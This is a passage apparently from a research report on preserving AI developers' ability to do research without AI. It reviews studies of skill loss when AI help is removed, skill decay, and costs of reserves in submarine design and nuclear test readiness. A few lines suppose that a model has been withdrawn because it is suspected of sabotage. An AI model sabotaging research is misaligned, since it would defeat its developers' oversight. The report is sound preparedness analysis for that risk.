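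A good fallback model would be enough preparation for the kinds of withdrawal that have happened so far. A human reserve is for a situation that hasn't happened yet, in which a company suspects every model it could use. The nearest thing to a trial of research without AI was the period in July before OpenAI restored code execution on its clusters. If OpenAI published how long that period lasted and what its researchers finished in that time, outsiders would have a first measurement of how well a leading developer copes when its agents stop.

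## How people perform when AI help is removed

No leading developer has measured how its researchers cope without AI, so the evidence comes from programmers, office workers, students and paid volunteers who lost access to a chatbot for a few minutes to a few weeks. Many of them got less done, but a fall in output can combine the loss of the tool's contribution, the time people need to readjust to working without it, and any skill they lost while relying on it.

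Suppose researchers complete *A* tasks a month with AI, *F* in their first month without it, and *L* once they have settled back into unaided work. Similar researchers who never relied on AI complete *N*. The total fall is then

*A* − *F* = (*A* − *N*) + (*L* − *F*) + (*N* − *L*),

where *A* − *N* is the tool's contribution, *L* − *F* is the cost of readjustment and *N* − *L* is the lasting loss of skill. With assumed values of 30 for *A*, 5 for *F*, 8 for *L* and 10 for *N*, output falls by 25 tasks, of which the missing tool accounts for 20, readjustment for 3 and lost skill for 2. A manager who saw this might think that the staff had forgotten how to do research, when most of the fall had nothing to do with their ability. Regular practice can't replace the tool. But it could raise *F* towards *N*, which in this example would double what the company achieves in the first month.

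Readjustment and lasting skill loss are hard to measure separately. Testing the same people again after a few weeks shows how much they have readjusted, though they may also have relearned some skills. Measuring lasting skill loss requires comparing them either with people who never relied on AI, who are probably scarce at an AI developer, or with records of their own performance before they relied on it.

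People sometimes learn from an AI tool and keep some of that skill when it is removed. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour. During outages, the agents kept part of that gain. The assistant had been trained on the best performers' conversations, so the agents had probably learned some of those performers' methods from it.

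### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared more than 8,000 professionals in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a software release. Over the next three working days the difference was no longer significant. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks and used Tor more, both of which can disguise a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had produced less because they were busy getting round the ban.

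Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban and found no significant change in overall output. The chance that an Italian user closed an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by about a third, from a base of 1.4%. But users with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with answers they couldn't tell were wrong.

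A longer comparison found a modest loss. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal throughout the four-week ban and in the weeks before and after it. Italian users' productivity, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed, fell by 6.4%, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the earlier result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture a cycle of design, coding, testing and feedback.

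The 6.4% is an average that includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If we assume that only a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using it, those users would have lost about 26% of their output. Many could also switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, which all remained available. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so working programmers had hardly had time to lose their skills. The ban therefore provides some evidence of how much a weak early tool contributed when substitutes were available, but almost none about skill loss.

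The way Italians got around the ban is more relevant to a reserve. During an outage, a researcher who found another way to reach a model would do no harm. But if a developer had withdrawn a model because it suspected the model of sabotage, a researcher who quietly consulted it from home could bring its influence back into the investigation. A developer can block access through its own systems, as some employers already block tools that disguise a user's location, but it has much less control over personal devices. Staff would need to understand why the model had been withdrawn, since a rule alone might not stop them from using it.

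### A drop after ten minutes of help

Performance can fall after very little use of AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes.

The first experiment gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. For the first twelve, a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The group that had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

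The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the unaided group and only 6 from the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

The second experiment corrected this by testing 667 people before any of them had AI. It also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed when the other group lost AI. After that, people who had had AI solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap was wider in a third experiment, in which 201 people answered reading-comprehension questions. Those who had had AI answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

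How people had used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the unaided group. The two kinds of user had done about equally well in the initial test, but the researchers did not assign people to ask for answers or hints, so the difference might reflect diligence. One sign of this is that the few who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the unaided group, although neither group had had AI help.

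Another possible explanation for the drop is motivation. Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they could skip problems without penalty, though skips counted as failures. Leaving out skipped problems shrinks the gap in the second experiment from six percentage points to about four, with success rates of roughly 79% and 83%. Giving up therefore accounts for some of the difference. Low motivation could account for more if people who had lost interest also took less care over the problems they attempted.

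People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the drop must come mainly from readjustment and missed practice. The unaided group had just worked through eleven similar problems by themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort feels excessive. They tested people only immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If it does, a researcher who has just lost access to an AI agent might abandon a tedious search through experiment logs too early.

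Penn State describes a study in which about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks both by hand and with AI. The study found that copying and pasting AI text can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. If AI were withdrawn, such doubts could make researchers reluctant to start unaided work even if they still had the skill to do it.

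### Four days without language models

In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. Ten people, most of them students, completed the study. They made at least five diary entries a day, recording moments when they wanted to use a model, and gave an interview afterwards.

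The participants found the four days frustrating. Web searches felt laborious, and several people underestimated how long their work would take. One had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others lowered their standards or put tasks off until the study was over. They were also reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they expected to be a nuisance, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the models. A reserve would depend on that kind of help, so a company whose researchers no longer ask one another about broken experiments would have to revive the habit.

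Without AI help, the participants could still search for information, develop their own ideas and work through arguments step by step. They reported that they understood the results better than when they accepted a model's reasoning, and that the finished work felt more like their own. They had time for fewer tasks, so they had to decide which ones mattered, and some realised that they had been handing over the core of their profession. These abilities are useful in an investigation, but the evidence for them comes from the participants' own accounts.

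Coding seems to have been harder. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". A student who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT said she would not have joined the study if she had had one that week.

Oh and colleagues argue that these difficulties show how people have reorganised their work around language models, and are not evidence of declining skill. That is plausible for the slow searches and missed deadlines. But they didn't measure anyone's skill, and all ten participants said that using language models had held back their learning. The student who had never coded alone had no earlier ability to lose, so time to readjust wouldn't help her because she would have to learn to code.

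A 2026 paper by Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha, described in NYU Tandon's *Research News* ("What Happens at Work When the AI Goes Away?"), proposes a way for organisations to think through the loss of AI before it happens. An organisation chooses a workplace that uses AI, an event that removes the AI, and an aftermath to consider. In one fictional example, a junior compliance analyst who has spent two years reviewing AI drafts struggles to write one when an audit suspends the system. In another, an elder-care facility can no longer afford its AI scheduling system, and staff discover that the old way of working depended on spreadsheets, handwritten logs and colleagues' knowledge that they can't easily recover. The paper contains no measurements, but its method could help a developer decide what to include in a drill.

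### Experienced developers who avoid unaided work

Experienced people can also dislike working without AI. The open-source developers in METR's trial had a median of ten years' experience, and many of them withheld tasks. One compared unaided work to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A third completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

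METR's measurements of speed hardly explain this reluctance. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers take 19% longer over their tasks. Ten of them returned for the later trial and took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range was from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took about 4% less time with AI, and this result was also compatible with no saving. METR believes the true gains were larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial.

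Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand or four hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand or two hours with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand or 36 hours with AI, an uplift of 2.2. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured uplift is only 1.25.

A reserve made up of volunteers would raise the same problem. The researchers most willing to work without AI are probably those who gain least from it. They would suit a dedicated reserve because they would lose least if AI were withdrawn, but a drill limited to volunteers would make a company too confident about how the rest of its staff would cope. The drill should include some people who would rather not take part, and it should count the tasks they leave unfinished as well as time the ones they finish. METR is considering short, intensive trials with better pay, and also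 a return to fixed tasks. Either approach would also suit a drill.

### What carries over to expert researchers

Expert researchers would probably give up less readily than the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They would know why the work mattered, their colleagues would notice if they skipped a difficult problem, and they have more knowledge to fall back on. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting the most. But on a later task without AI, the benefit lasted mainly among senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain. Experience may help people both learn from an assistant and manage without it. The experiment covered only three months of drafting, though, so the result may not apply to researchers who have handed whole experiments to agents for a year.

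Experience gives less protection when the system is new. Riva and colleagues also review a randomised study in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who didn't. A researcher with 15 years' experience may face much the same problem with a training system that agents rewrote last month. Practice on older systems would preserve general skill, but someone would still have to learn the new one, perhaps delaying an investigation.

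The way researchers use AI day to day could reduce this problem. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, also in the review, unrestricted access to an AI tutor lowered later exam results by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. The fraction experiment also compared answers with hints, but this one tested different tutors on students directly. Researchers who ask agents to explain a system before changing it might similarly remain more capable without AI. This would slow them down a little, and nobody appears to have tested it on research staff.

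The immediate drop in output at a frontier AI developer would probably be much larger than any measured so far, even if its researchers had lost no skill, but its size can't be predicted from these studies. A fraction problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas research depends on knowing things like why a colleague changed a setting two weeks ago or which of 50 runs failed. If agents now keep track of such things, researchers would lose that information along with the help. The developer's tools are also much stronger than those that Italian programmers lost in 2023 or that METR's volunteers gave up in 2025.

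Recovery on familiar work might then be fairly quick, but the evidence for this is thin. The Italian studies conflict on what happened after the first few days, and the diary study ended after four days. To find out more, a developer could have randomly chosen researchers work unaided for a month and give them tasks of equal difficulty on the first day, at the end of the first week and at the end of the month. Improvement over the month would show how much of the initial drop was temporary. To estimate lasting skill loss, as a study of endoscopists has tried to do, the developer would also need to know how well the same researchers worked before they began relying on agents.

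## How fast unused research ability decays

No study has measured how fast researchers at a leading AI developer lose the ability to work without AI. That speed limits how long a company can leave its reserve without practice. A list of people who used to do research without AI may be enough if the loss takes ten years, but it will soon be worthless if the loss takes six months. Psychologists have measured the decay of simpler skills, medical researchers have tested doctors who use AI, and economists have estimated how quickly factories lose production know-how.

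### How quickly people lose a skill

To measure skill decay, psychologists train people, leave them without practice for a while and test them again. They express the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group, so they can compare skills as different as typing and first aid. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer to the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

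*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated that analysis on studies from the same period but included only skills with a physical component, such as typing. The table gives the average change in performance in each analysis.

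| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Number of results | Physical skills, accuracy only (Tatel) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
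| Over a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

The losses don't grow steadily, probably because each row mixes different tasks and some rows contain very few results. In several studies in the 1998 analysis, people memorised nonsense syllables, which may explain the large loss within a week. Tatel gives the 1998 figure for more than a year as −1.40 in one place. Still, both analyses found losses of more than one standard deviation after six months or longer.

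Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's later, much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, again only for physical skills. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People had lost half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

In Tatel's earlier version, only about 5% of the gain in accuracy was left after 15 months. If research ability decayed this fast, someone who had written no code by hand for 15 months would be almost a beginner again, which is hard to believe. Most participants in these studies had learned the skill only recently, whereas many researchers worked by hand for years. The long-term figures also depend on few studies. Of the 493 periods without practice that Tatel examined, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer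 than a year.

The type of task also matters, but the evidence for research is mixed. Arthur and colleagues' 1998 analysis found a loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mainly mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones, so research ability might decay faster than typing. But Tatel found that people retain complex, realistic tasks better than simple laboratory ones, and research is complex. The 1998 analysis also found a much larger loss in accuracy (1.02 standard deviations) than in speed (0.33). Tatel warns against comparing these figures directly, because people can trade speed for accuracy. Even so, a researcher who is out of practice may work at a normal pace but make more mistakes, which would be dangerous when investigating a suspect model.

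### Overlearning and relearning

Overlearning is practice that continues after a person can already do a task correctly. Someone who can type a page without errors may gain little speed from typing ten more, but the movements become more automatic and need less attention. A 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel discusses found that overlearning improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of their studies didn't include enough information to tell how much overlearning occurred.

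Tatel suspects that how well people retain a skill depends on whether they practised it enough for it to become automatic, which few do in training. In one study, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. A researcher who wrote training code by hand for ten years should retain the skill much better than one who did it for six months before agents took over. When choosing people for a reserve, a developer should therefore ask how long they worked without AI as well as how recently.

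People can also recover a skill faster than they first learned it. In an experiment published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. He and other early experimenters, who mostly tested themselves, performed worse at first after a break but regained their old standard in far fewer attempts than it had originally taken to reach it.

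Psychologists have two main explanations for forgetting, and both allow quick recovery. One is that the memory of how to do something weakens with disuse. It may not disappear completely, though, and a person who still remembers the order of the steps and what a good result looks like can correct their own mistakes. The other is that newer habits interfere with the old skill, which is still there and may return after a few attempts. For an AI researcher, the newer habit would be handing every problem to an agent.

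Quick recovery makes skill decay harder to measure. If a golfer takes ten putts after a year away, misses the first badly and sinks the rest, the average score will hide most of the loss. Tatel tried to use only the first attempt in each study, but many studies reported only an average. This may be one reason 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation showed people doing better after the break than before it.

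### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that AI itself can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. An AI system can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. This let the researchers compare unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

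Before they began using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI (22.4%). The fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association with AI use remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI use caused the fall, it did so even though each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

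AI may not have caused the lower detection rate. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or a busier schedule could explain the decline. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

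The results of examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If AI helped and only unaided work had suffered, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors had become less careful even when they had AI, or something else, such as their workload, had lowered detection in general.

The fall was also very uneven, at 15.1 percentage points among the five women and 2.9 among the 14 men. The rate at one centre fell by 12.1 points from 39.7%, the highest starting rate of the four. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

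In a letter that shares its main title with the study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled periods of work with it switched off. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors compare their result with the loss of manual skill among pilots who rely on automation, but say their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

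*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence about doctors' skills after exposure to AI. A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth at least 5 mm across. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after removal was not significantly different from their rate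 before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline in Poland may therefore have been a temporary change in attention that disappears once AI is withdrawn. This would be good news for a reserve, but the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

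Doctors in both countries also still performed every examination themselves, handling the instrument and watching the screen, so they kept practising most of the skill. A researcher who gives an agent a whole experiment gets much less practice and could lose more ability than either group.

### How organisations forget

An organisation's know-how includes routines, shared tools and knowledge of whom to ask, so it can decline even if each employee remembers everything. Economists usually model organisational forgetting with the equation

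*K*(*t* + 1) = *λK*(*t*) + *q*(*t*),

where *K*(*t*) is the stock of know-how in month *t*, *λ* is the share the organisation keeps from one month to the next, and *q*(*t*) is what it adds through new practice. If practice stops, *q* is zero and the stock halves every ln 0.5 / ln *λ* months. That is about 13.5 months when *λ* is 0.95, but about 69 months when *λ* is 0.99. A dormant reserve would be of some use for about a year in the first case and for several years in the second.

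If practice continues at a steady rate, know-how settles at the level where each month's gain equals each month's loss, which is

*K* = *q* / (1 − *λ*).

A group that practises at a tenth of the full rate therefore ends up with a tenth of full know-how, whatever the value of *λ*. If it starts with full know-how, the share left after *t* months is 0.1 + 0.9*λ*^*t*. With *λ* at 0.95, this is 59% after one year and 36% after two, compared with 54% and 29% for a group that doesn't practise at all. On these numbers, a rotating reserve in which everyone works unaided one day in ten would be hardly better than a dormant one for the first two years.

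This is probably too pessimistic. In the model, lost know-how takes as long to regain as it took to acquire. With *λ* at 0.95, a group that had fallen to 29% would need about 25 months of full practice to get back to 80%. People who have done the work before would probably recover much sooner. Occasional practice might also slow the loss of know-how (raising *λ*) as well as add a little each month (raising *q*). Tatel found that people who had a few chances to use a skill, or even just took an earlier test, lost accuracy more slowly.

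Output may also fall proportionally less than know-how. Factories often need about a fifth less labour per unit each time their experience doubles. If research followed the same rule, which is an assumption, a group with a tenth of full know-how would need about 2.1 times as much labour to do the same work.

Economists estimate *λ* by finding the value at which past production best predicts how much labour the next unit will take. If *λ* is 1, a ship built two years ago affects the prediction as much as one built last month. If *λ* is much lower, only recent ships affect it much.

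*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. It estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its know-how from one month to the next, which would leave only 3% after a year without production. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) found much slower forgetting in Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner. It estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% a month, which would leave 61% after a year and gives a half-life of 17 months.

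Low estimates of *λ* are open to doubt because productivity can fall for reasons other than forgetting. If a yard changes the design of its ships or takes on untrained workers, each ship may need more labour. Thompson (2007) re-examined the wartime yards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and concluded that they had forgotten less than earlier studies had claimed.

Lockheed's figure is therefore a more sensible starting point for a developer than the original shipyard figure, although it comes from a single aircraft programme. At that rate, a reserve left idle for two years would have about 38% of its know-how left. But building the same aircraft repeatedly is very different from research, where each project is partly new.

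### What is different about AI research

AI research methods change quickly, so a person who forgets nothing can still fall behind. The model can include this by multiplying *λ* by the share of know-how that stays relevant each month. Suppose a group remembers 99% of what it knows each month, but 3% of that knowledge goes out of date. The effective *λ* is then about 0.96, and the half-life falls from 69 months to 17. AI could make this worse by speeding up research. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, methods there may be going out of date about twice as fast as before.

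Reserve members who kept practising the methods of 2024 would maintain their skills well, but those skills would be of limited use. Benkard found a similar problem at Lockheed, where experience of building one version of the TriStar carried over only partly to another. A dedicated reserve would need to follow the company's current research closely enough to reproduce its main methods by hand.

Experienced people also leave, and hiring can shrink their share of the staff further. Suppose everyone at a company has done research without AI, 15% of them leave each year, the total staff grows by 50% a year, and no recruit has ever worked without AI. After two years, 72% of the original staff remain, but they make up only 32% of the company. Real companies also hire experienced researchers, so the true share might be higher, but it will still tend to fall as fewer people anywhere learn to do research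 without AI.

Recruits who have always used AI have no old skill to recover. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it. The advantage of relearning applies only to people who have been deskilled. The others need as long as it takes to train a researcher, so a developer that waits for an emergency will start too late. In a letter published with that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose that trainee doctors have regular sessions with AI switched off. New researchers could do the same, perhaps by building and debugging a small training system by hand in their first months.

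A company's code can become unfamiliar even if its staff and their skills stay the same. If agents replaced a random 5% of the code each month, for example, only 54% of the code that staff knew would remain after a year. Staff would have to learn the new code from scratch, which takes longer than relearning code they once knew. The only remedy is for someone to study each important system as it changes.

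The skills most at risk are those researchers have handed over almost completely to AI, such as writing experiment code, searching logs and finding out why a training run failed. Research judgement should last much longer, because researchers still use it every day. A reserve with limited time should practise the handed-over skills first.

### Measuring decay in researchers

Developers have had little research to guide them. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, though their keyword search may have missed papers that used other terms. Riva and colleagues note that researchers have largely inferred generative AI's effects on organisations rather than measured them.

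A developer would not learn much by asking its staff how rusty they felt. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers and caution that people may not know how far their own skills have declined. A proper study would have to test people's work, and it could run as follows:

1. About 200 researchers complete a set of realistic tasks without AI, so that the developer knows their starting level.
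2. The developer randomly assigns half of them to work as usual with AI and the other half to work unaided one day in ten.
3. It tests a different third of each group after three, six and twelve months, because an earlier test would give people practice. It also assigns tasks to sessions at random, so that later tests are no harder than earlier ones on average.
4. Each test lasts two weeks. The developer scores the first day separately, to distinguish what people can do immediately from what they can relearn.
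5. Half of the tasks use a copy of the code from the start of the study, and half use the company's current systems. A decline on the old code shows forgetting, while any extra decline on the current systems shows the effect of new methods and unfamiliar code.
6. People who don't know which group a researcher belongs to score the work without using AI, and record speed and errors separately.

A study with a single test at the end would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a difference of half a standard deviation. That is roughly the accuracy people lose in six months at Tatel and Ackerman's rate. If the starting test predicted later scores well, with a correlation of 0.7, about 32 people per group would be enough. Comparing two groups at three different times, with different people tested each time, would then require about 190 researchers.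 A smaller developer could drop the three-month test, or several companies could pool their results.

Such a study would measure decay only from the day it began, and many researchers have already relied on agents for a year or more. To estimate what they have lost so far, a developer could find bugs in its records that staff fixed by hand in 2022, restore the old code and have researchers of similar experience fix the same bugs unaided. If they took much longer, that would suggest that skills had declined. The comparison would be rough, because few companies recorded exactly how long each fix took, and the researchers in 2022 were working on code they used every day.

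## What a reserve costs to keep

Regular practice slows the loss of unaided research ability, but it costs money. No AI developer has published an estimate of what a human reserve would cost. The closest comparable figures come from the American and British governments, which have had to decide whether to keep submarine designers and nuclear-weapons testers in practice when there was no work for them.

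### Submarine designers with nothing to design

In 2005 the US Navy was finishing the design of its Virginia-class submarines and did not expect to start a new class for several years. It asked the American research organisation RAND whether to pay designers through the gap or let them go and rebuild the workforce later. RAND modelled how designers and engineers joined, gained experience, left and retired at the two shipyards that could do the work, Electric Boat and Newport News. In the model, if a yard had too few experienced people when the next design began, the work took longer and cost more. RAND assumed that the design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of labour.

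| RAND's forecast | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of filling the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gap and new design together | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design if the yard rebuilds instead | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay if the yard rebuilds instead | About 3 years | About 7 years |

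Keeping a core of designers was cheaper at both yards, but only in forecasts. Much of the data on hiring, training and productivity came from the shipyards, which stood to gain if the Navy paid to keep their staff. RAND compared the figures with those of other yards to check that they were reasonable.

The designers would also have needed work to do. In their summary of the study, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) suggest upgrades to the Virginia class or designs that the Navy might never build, but doubt that these would preserve skills as well as work on a new class. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at new design. Supervising AI agents might be a similarly poor substitute for doing research by hand.

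RAND's cheapest option was to start the next submarine design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, for a total of $2.9 billion at either yard. The designers would have stayed in practice by doing work the Navy needed anyway. An AI developer could copy this by giving its reserve researchers a slow but useful project.

The comparison fails because the Navy was almost certain to need another submarine, whereas a developer may never need unaided research. RAND estimated that spending $0.6 billion at Electric Boat during the gap between designs would cut the cost of the later design from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion. Had the new submarine been uncertain, that spending would have been worthwhile only if the chance of needing it was above 60%. At Newport News, where $0.9 billion would save $3 billion, the threshold would have been 30%. If a developer is much less likely than that to need its reserve,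 the reserve must save far more relative to its cost to be worth keeping.

Britain let its submarine design and building skills lapse. Its last Vanguard-class submarine was under construction in 1993, and the government did not sign a contract for the next class, Astute, until 1997. Astute's design cost grew by 112% and its design schedule by 84%. RAND later called the gap between the two classes a big contributor to these overruns, because design and building skills had atrophied and both government and industry had greatly underestimated the effect.

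The overrun can't be used to estimate the cost of lost skill, because it had other causes too. The Ministry of Defence had given more responsibility to an inexperienced contractor, cut its staff at the shipyard from about 50 to four, and wrongly assumed that design software would save labour. It had also expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten turned out to be new or extensively modified.

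RAND did not always advise Britain to avoid such gaps. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the ministry keep a core of designers when demand was low, but the later account says that the ministry's mistake was failing to anticipate the gap's effect and to budget for rebuilding. An AI developer could also keep no reserve and plan for the delay, but it would need to know how long rebuilding takes. Its mistakes would probably be quicker to fix than a shipyard's, since a researcher can often rerun a faulty experiment within hours.

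### Readiness to test nuclear weapons

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but a 1993 presidential directive required it to be able to resume testing within two to three years. This capability was close to a dormant reserve, because most of the people it depended on had other jobs or had retired, and much of the equipment was in storage.

By 2002 the government planned to spend $10 million a year on staying ready to conduct a nuclear test, or about $25,000 for each of the roughly 400 key positions that a test would require. In *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002), the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that the government might not be able to meet its deadline for conducting a test. The Nevada test site and its contractors had lost nearly half of their experienced staff in five years. Existing staff couldn't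 fill at least 36 of the site's 209 key positions.

The remedies worked less well in practice than planned. Nevada had a "Retiree Corps", but many of its volunteers had done nothing for the programme since they retired, and nobody had recorded whether they could still do the work. The mentoring scheme attracted too few people. Several trained employees told the auditors that training was not an adequate substitute for taking part in a real test. The site checked its readiness with a computer simulation that could only reproduce the way people had run tests in 1992. A developer's emergency plan could similarly go out of date if it described tools that agents had since replaced.

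An internal study estimated that another $5 million a year would ensure that the existing deadline for preparing a nuclear test could be met. The government wanted to shorten that deadline to 18 months. Kucia's *Energy Department Endorses Shorter Preparation for Nuclear Test* reports that the department expected this to cost $83 million over about three years and then $25–30 million a year. The department rejected a target of six or twelve months as much more expensive and disruptive. Congressional critics quoted by the American Institute of Physics used a higher figure of $45 million a year, and objected that the department hadn't maintained even the existing standard.

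The extra money helped. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) reports that by 2006 the country had regained a solid 24-month capability, though not the 18 months it had wanted. Staff updated procedures, replaced expired components and restored old instruments. They also carried out Unicorn, an underground experiment that produced no nuclear explosion but resembled a real test more closely than earlier experiments had. It revealed many problems that the planners could fix.

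Funding fell after 2006, and by 2011 readiness had declined somewhat. The department had no funded programme to train replacements for key staff and could not have fully judged the competence of any it did train. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the current target as 36 months for a test with limited measurements, assuming legal obstacles can be overcome. The laboratories now maintain readiness through other work, including 34 experiments without a nuclear explosion since 1992. As of August 2025, nobody had tried the arrangement by conducting an actual nuclear test.

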